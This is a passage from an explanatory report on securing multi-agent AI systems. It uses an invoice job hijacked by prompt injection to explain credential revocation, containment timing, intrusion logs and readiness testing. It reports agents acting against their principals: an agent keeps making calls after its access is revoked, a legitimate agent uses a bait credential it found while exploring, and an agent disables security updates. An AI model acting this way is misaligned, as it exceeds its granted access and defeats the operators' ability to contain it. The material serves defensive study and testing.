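Changing entry 137 changes its code and the code of every later entry. An attacker who controls the log server could recompute all of these codes, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest one outside that server.

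### Revoking a job that is still running

Now suppose the company finds out sooner. The payment system has queued the 200 payments and sends one to the bank every second. The payment to supplier 137 goes out at 10:07:17, and the bank replies at once that the name on the account doesn't match. The last 63 payments are still in the queue. The payment worker has ended, but the planner is still running.

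#### New workers and the planner

The harness should first refuse to start any more workers for the job. If someone cancels the payments before that, the planner may start another payment worker to resubmit them.

The authorization server then cancels the planner's token. In the design with exchanged tokens, the planner can use its token only at that server, so the cancellation takes effect immediately. If the planner were using the finance manager's login, the company would have to end her sessions in every system she uses.

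#### Tokens further down the chain

The server also has to cancel every token it issued using the planner's token. The supplier workers' tokens have already expired, but if the bank's warning had come at 10:02, the server would have had to cancel 200 live ledger tokens.

Cancelling every token below the planner leaves the payment worker's token valid, because the server issued that token directly on the manager's approval. To cancel it too, the revocation order has to name the whole job, and the server must have recorded the job on each token it issued.

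A revocation order can also cancel too much. *VERA* (2026) points out that one agent may get its authority from several parents. If an invoice job and the travel-expenses system both delegate authority to the same currency-conversion agent, stopping the invoice job shouldn't stop travel expenses. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that the shared agent must explicitly switch to its other source of authority before it continues. Otherwise it could finish work for the cancelled job under the travel system's permission.

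#### Cached permissions

A gateway may accept a token without asking the server whether it is still valid. Many tokens carry a signature that the gateway can quickly check by itself, but the signature stays correct after the server cancels the token. Unless the gateway gets newer information, such a token works until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account (API Evangelist, 2026). Gateways also save earlier decisions to avoid repeating checks.

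*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) measured what happens when a revocation doesn't reach every gateway. The researchers set up eight gateways and two relays, each of which sent revocations to four of the gateways. Both relays confirmed that they had received and stored the revocation, but the researchers had blocked one relay's connection to its gateways. Those four gateways allowed all 112 calls sent to them, while the other four refused all 113 of theirs. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and again when the researchers rebuilt the setup and repeated the test. Once they removed the block, all eight gateways refused every call.

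The researchers chose to cut off half the gateways, so the result isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. It does show that "delivered" is the wrong thing to wait for. Up to the point where a relay stores the revocation, a successful case and a failed one look identical. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if

the issuer has recorded it, and for every gateway g: g has confirmed that it refuses the token, and no forbidden action has taken effect through g

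Checking the last condition needs evidence from the tool itself, such as the bank's record of payments. The check covers only known gateways during a fixed period, so a forgotten ninth gateway would not appear in the result.

Another test used a live agent, in 20 runs with working revocation and 20 with the faulty relay. When the gateways refused its calls, the agent made 31 more attempts in total and achieved nothing. With the faulty relay, it made 344 calls, 145 of which changed a file or database.

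#### Actions already in the queue

None of these steps affects the 63 waiting payments, because the payment system checked the token when the payments entered the queue and does not check it again when they leave.

Cancelling the task in the agent software may not help either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found a case in each where an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Often the framework had stopped waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. The tests used small scripted programs with no language model, so they show that the frameworks allow this but not how often it happens.

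The system that carries out an action has to check its authorization, so a payment system should confirm before sending each payment that the job behind it is still authorized. In scripted tests by Zhu and Wang, an action that had already been scheduled still went through when they only cancelled the task or stopped issuing new authority. It failed, even after a restart, when the tool also refused anything from the cancelled job.

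A message can still be travelling between two systems whose queues are both empty, so empty queues don't prove that everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore matches every message sent with one received. If a system can't supply the information for this check, the protocol returns "indeterminate", and it never treats a timeout as success. An outside payment provider may well be unable to supply it, and the company should find that out before it needs to stop a payment.

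### How long each step takes

The delays below are invented, except for the limits set by token lifetimes. They are measured from the order to stop the job, given at 10:07:17.

| Step | Delay in the invoice job | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop new workers | Under a second, if the harness checks the job's status before each launch | Time to the last launch event |
| Cancel the planner's authority | Under a second; without an order, nearly eight minutes until its token expires | Time to the last token the server issues for the job |
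| Cancel the tokens below | A few seconds to tell every gateway; without an order, up to five minutes | Time until the last gateway confirms |
| Clear cached permissions | Up to 60 seconds, if gateways save decisions for a minute | Keep sending a harmless call with a cancelled test token through each gateway until it refuses |
| Hold queued payments | About a second; without a check, 63 seconds, when the queue is empty | Time to the last payment in the bank's records |

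The total delay is that of the slowest step if one command starts all five, but the delays add up if an administrator works through five screens. The systems' clocks also have to agree, or the measurements will be unreliable. Liu and colleagues kept the clocks on their 16 machines within 10 milliseconds of one another.

What a delay costs depends on how fast the agent works. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, puts a simple upper limit on it:

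unauthorized calls ≤ calls per second × seconds until the token stops working

At 100 calls a second, a stolen token that lasts another minute allows 6,000 calls. Notifying the gateways directly that the token has been revoked cuts that to 500, assuming a five-second network delay. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, also simulated tokens that stop working after 50 uses, which allowed 50 calls at any speed. His simulations mostly confirm his own arithmetic, but a limit on uses suits short-lived workers well. A supplier worker makes ten calls, so its tokens can be limited to ten calls in total, even if a thief copies them. Because each worker has its own limit, someone who stole all 200 workers' tokens could still make up to 2,000 calls. To enforce the limits, the gateways would also need to share a count of uses.

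### Faster than a meeting

The delays in the table don't include the time before anybody gives the order, which is probably the longest delay in most companies. In September 2026, attackers used hundreds of AI agents to attack organizations that run PaperCut, a print-management program. According to GreyNoise, a company that tracks attacks across the internet, the attackers broke into at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

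The 26-second figure comes from parallel attacks on separate organizations. For a company defending itself, the time attackers take to get from first access to full control of its accounts matters more. The attackers gained full control at only 12 organizations, taking between five and 144 minutes. A company that can revoke access within a minute of detecting the intrusion has a good chance of interrupting even the fastest of these attacks, but waiting for a five-minute token to expire might be too slow.

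Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites other intrusions that took several hours and recommends measuring the time from detection to containment. He also advises companies to decide in advance which steps software may take automatically and which ones the security team may take without asking. In the invoice job, software could hold the queue automatically when the bank's warning arrives. A person would need more than a minute to read the warning and find the right screen, and all 63 payments would have gone by then. The security team could then cancel the rest of the job without asking, and would need the finance manager's approval only to restart it.

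### Reading the log afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. An investigator who spent 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, and spending 30 seconds on each group would take about 52 hours.

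Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the log of its security incident and finished in hours what would usually take days (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It ran the model on its own machines, so the credentials recorded in the log never left the company. In the invoice job, the log may include the text that hijacked worker 137. That text could also hijack an agent analyzing the log, so the agent should have no tools that can change anything.

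More detail makes a log more useful but also larger and more sensitive. The Five Eyes guidance warns that agents' logs are often long and repetitive. If each of a worker's ten calls adds 2,000 tokens to its context, saving the whole context at every call stores 110,000 tokens, while saving only the new text stores 20,000 and loses nothing.

Full logs also contain suppliers' bank details and a minute-by-minute record of what employees asked for. The company can keep short entries in the main log and put the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open. A hash in each entry can show whether anyone has altered the text. But a plain hash doesn't hide an eight-digit account number, because a computer can try all 100 million possibilities. The HMAC function used in macaroons prevents this because it requires a secret key. The company can delete the full text sooner than the short entries,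 but not before suppliers have had time to notice a missing payment.

### False alarms and half-finished jobs

A company that stops jobs automatically will sometimes stop them for no reason. If a monitor wrongly flags one worker in 200, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

If every alarm halted the whole job, the job would run uninterrupted in only about four or five months of the year. Revoking only the flagged worker's credential and having an employee take over its supplier disrupts the job far less, provided that each worker has its own credential.

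*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a more selective alarm, a bait credential that no legitimate job needs. In one test, the gateway revoked three attacking agents' access as soon as they used the bait. This happened 39 to 59 seconds after they received it, mostly because they took that long to try it. The gateway refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the bait while exploring, used it instead and lost its access.

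Responding to a correct alarm can also cause problems. The 63 suppliers whose payments are on hold may have done nothing wrong, and some may charge for late payment. One more payment may have gone out just as the hold took effect, and the company won't know until the bank confirms it. Holding the queued payments is better than deleting them, because an employee can release them after checking the accounts.

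Restarting the job after a pause can pay suppliers twice. Khan found that resuming repeated actions from the interrupted step in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, another action in the same step went ahead while the run was waiting for the answer.

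Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds actions during a pause and rejects repeats of actions it has already allowed. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond per action, but it works only if no tool can bypass it. For payments, the company can give each invoice a fixed reference number and have the payment system reject a second payment with the same number.

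The bank may or may not be able to recall the money sent to the false account. Before the job runs next month, somebody also has to remove the false account number from any notes the planner keeps on supplier 137.

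## Judging whether a system is ready and how much authority to give it

Before next month's run, the company has to decide whether its agents should still make payments at all. Several government agencies have published relevant advice, but most of it is general, so the company has to turn it into tests that the invoice job can pass or fail.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published their guidance on May 1, 2026. It divides the risks of agents into five kinds:

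| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker poses as the agent | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | Someone sets the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
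| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximize uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads through the connections between agents and tools | Agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment approval, and no one can find out which of them made the error |

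One incident can belong to several of these categories. The false bank account for supplier 137 is a structural problem because it spreads through trusted messages, and it is also an accountability problem if the logs don't show where the account number came from. The list helps reviewers notice what a review has left out, but it's a poor way to count problems because the same incident can be counted more than once.

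The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. Agents should use mutual TLS for every call to a service or another agent, and authenticate again before each privileged call. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. The exchanged tokens in the invoice job meet most of these recommendations.

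The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples of such actions are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents adds little if they all run the same model.

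The guidance also says organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." For repetitive work, the agencies suggest first asking whether the organization could simplify or drop the process.

Many companies are already well past this limit. The guidance itself notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense, and most organizations in one survey described earlier let agents act without human sign-off. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments and talks with industry, describes people routinely sharing their own logins with agents and developers using long-lived keys because they are often the fastest way to get an agent working.

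The limit makes more sense as a starting position than as a permanent rule. Taken literally, it would rule out much of the invoice job, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive and payments are hard to reverse. The agencies give a good deal of advice on high-impact actions, which would be pointless if they expected nobody to let agents take any. They end the guidance by telling organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand in steps, and they link their caution to the immaturity of today's standards and evaluation methods.

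Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped write the guidance, issued its own interim advice on August 20. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should first work out how much autonomy an agent needs. They should also be able to halt it immediately and regularly reconsider whether its autonomy is still justified. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's three levels of autonomy: a person acts on the agent's suggestions, a person approves each step, or the agent acts alone.

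Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC's rule that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the company can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The rule is good, but "contain" needs a numerical limit before anyone can tell whether the invoice job meets it.

### NIST's unfinished projects

NIST has two projects that could eventually supply more detail. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would produce a practice guide, with example systems built by the center from commercial products. It would cover agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help if a supplier's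 agent contacted the planner directly.

Booth and colleagues asked the public many questions in their paper, including how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places. Both questions matter for swarms. NIST received over 600 formal responses to the paper, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

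NCCoE still has to write a project description, so the practice guide is probably a long way off. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and the center is still accepting feedback. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence.") On October 27 the center added a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

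The other project is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a full set of controls adjusted to one kind of system. NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. When it last updated the project page, on October 20, 2026, that fiscal year had ended, and the page offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The multi-agent overlay was still a proposal, so companies that already run such systems can't wait for it.

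### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 of the many other security frameworks. A language model had generated about 1,700 possible threats to multi-agent systems, which the researchers organized into 193 threats in nine categories. They scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every threat and expected a framework to average at least 2.

The Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3% coverage. It belongs to OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project. The percentage is easy to misread, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category. That would be impossible if OWASP had dealt fully with 65.3% of the threats. The figure is more likely OWASP's average score as a share of the maximum:

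0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96

If so, OWASP's average was just below the expected 2, and a framework that scored 1 on every threat would still get 33%. OWASP scored 3 on only 14.5% of the threats, so it scored 2 on about 67% and 1 on about 19%. It ranked first because it addressed most of the threats to some extent, though it covered few of them thoroughly.

OWASP's lead isn't surprising, since it wrote its material for agents, while most of the frameworks assume software that follows a predictable path and has clear trust boundaries. OWASP also scored highest on system design. A generative AI toolkit from the Pentagon's digital and AI office scored highest on development and operation.

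The frameworks did worst on non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231, and on data leakage, with 1.340. Non-determinism means an agent may act differently on the same input. A planner that ignored a false bank account in one test might accept it in the next, so passing once is weak evidence that it will pass again.

The method made low scores likely. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented, so frameworks got no credit for handling those familiar risks well. A low-scoring framework therefore adds little on swarms but may still be good. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what to read first, but it can't show whether a company's own controls work.

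### An acceptance test for the invoice job

To find that out, the company can attack a copy of its own system. The Five Eyes guidance recommends such exercises. It also warns that current ways of evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and can leave gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible."

Sending the agents malicious invoices and counting how many work has exactly this weakness. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once:

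1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95%

A different wording could have a different success rate, so the tester would have to start again.

It's easier to assume that the attack has already worked. The tester replaces the model in worker 137 with a script that does whatever an attacker would want, much as Dantuluri and Sundi did when they tested LangGraph. A few runs are enough because the gateway's fixed rules should give the same result each time. The copy contains invented suppliers, and every payment goes to an account the company owns. The time limits below are also invented, and another company might choose stricter ones.

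| Test | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count what worker 137 can reach | 2 of 400 attempts to read suppliers' data succeed, and nothing else does | A third attempt succeeds, or the token works from another computer |
| Try a forbidden combination through two workers | No payment to the false account, no ledger data sent outside, and legitimate versions of both actions go through | One false payment or one leak, or the gateway blocks a legitimate version |
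| Revoke the job | Every gateway refuses the job's tokens within 10 seconds, and at most one more payment leaves the queue | A gateway accepts a call after 10 seconds, or a second payment leaves |
| Trace one payment | Within 30 minutes, an investigator names the finance manager and finds the invoice behind the account number | The trail ends at an account or an agent, or the investigator has to guess |

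#### Counting reach

The script makes 400 attempts, trying to read the attachment and the ledger records of each of the 200 suppliers. Only the two attempts for supplier 137 should succeed. All 400 would succeed with the original shared account. The script then tries payroll, the payment tool and everything else in the inventory. The tester also copies the token to another computer and repeats the attempts there.

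If the company limits each token to ten calls, the tester needs a new token for every ten attempts. Otherwise the gateway would refuse the last 390 attempts because the token had reached its limit, and a token that could open every supplier's records might seem to pass. The tester should run the same test on the planner, especially if it still uses the finance manager's login.

#### Combining two workers

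In this test, worker 137 reports a false bank account. A second script takes the planner's place and passes the account number to the payment worker without checking it, so the result doesn't depend on whether the planner's model would detect the false account. The gateway should refuse the payment because the account isn't in the supplier records.

If the company lets workers email suppliers about missing pages, the tester also simulates a data theft. Worker 12 reads a ledger record and passes it to worker 137, which tries to email it to an outsider. A gateway that checks each worker's history separately will fail this test.

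A gateway that refused everything would stop both attacks, so the tester also checks that it allows a payment to supplier 137's real account and, in a separate run, an email about a missing page sent before any worker has opened the ledger.

#### Timing the stop

The tester stops the job at two points, once at 10:02, while 200 workers hold live tokens, and once with 63 payments still in the queue. The tester measures the time from the stop order to the last action that took effect, using the records of the ledger and the bank rather than the agent software's reports.

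At 500 calls a minute, the workers can make about 83 calls in ten seconds. The system described earlier would fail this test if its gateways saved their decisions for a minute. The company would then have to make the gateways discard saved decisions as soon as the order arrives. The payment queue would probably pass.

#### Tracing a payment

Someone who didn't build the system gives an investigator only the number of one payment. The investigator has to trace the payment along two separate trails, one back to the finance manager and the other to the invoice that supplied the account number.

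The payment should be at least three weeks old, because supplier 137 took that long to ask about its money. A company may be able to trace yesterday's payment easily but have already deleted the text that led to last month's. If the agents haven't paid anyone yet, the company can use a ledger query instead.

### From reading to paying

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases. The NCSC likewise advises companies to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the invoice job there are three sensible steps:

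| Step | What the agents may do | What has to pass first | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | Read attachments and the ledger, and report mismatches | Reach, tracing and the 10:02 stop | Enter and send every payment |
| Reversible changes | Mark invoices as matched and prepare draft payments | The combination test as well | Check each draft and send it |
| Payments with approval | Submit payments to accounts already on record | All four tests, including the stop with payments in the queue | Approve each payment, and phone suppliers that report a new account |

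A system that fails the reach test shouldn't work with live data, even to read it. Neither should one that fails the tracing test, because the company couldn't find the cause of any later problem. If the system passes both but lets a false account through in the combination test, the agents can still find mismatches while employees handle the payments. If the only problem is that the payment queue is too slow to stop, the agents can prepare drafts.

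A few months without an incident cannot replace the tests. In three monthly runs, the agents check 600 invoices. If employees recheck them all and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 0.5%, because at that rate the chance of 600 correct results would be only about 5% (0.995^600). This is good evidence that the agents can match invoices, but almost no evidence of how they would handle an attack, since there may not have been one.

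There is no fourth step that lets the agents pay without approval, because the Five Eyes agencies advise against letting agents take high-impact actions unapproved. Even the third step goes beyond the agencies' low-risk limit, so a company that takes that step should name the person who accepts the risk. The finance manager is the obvious choice, provided she understands the risk, because she already owns all three kinds of agent in the inventory.

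### When to cut access back

The Five Eyes guidance also recommends withdrawing autonomy and access after failures, and restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it does something unexpected. Several signs would justify this in the invoice job:

- A worker keeps asking for records outside its scope. An honest supplier worker should have no calls refused.
- The planner tries to start a worker that no template covers.
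- The log shows a payment without the report that led to it.
- Reviewers approve all 200 payments in ten minutes, or three seconds each. NIST compares this habit to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one just to make them stop.
- Another team starts acting on the agents' reports without telling the finance manager.

After a change of model, tool or toolkit version, the old test results no longer apply, even if nothing has gone wrong. The agents should go back to producing only drafts until the company has repeated the tests.

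In most of these cases, lowering the system's authority by one step is enough. For example, if reviewers have stopped reading the payments, the agents can prepare drafts while the company reduces the number of approvals it asks for. But if a credential is stolen, the company should revoke the whole job.

Waiting a month shouldn't be enough to regain access. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) advises organizations to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. Its definition of a control incident excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do, so the hijacking of worker 137 wouldn't count. The company should still follow the advice. After the false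 payment, it should add the account-number check and repeat the combination test before the agents submit another payment.
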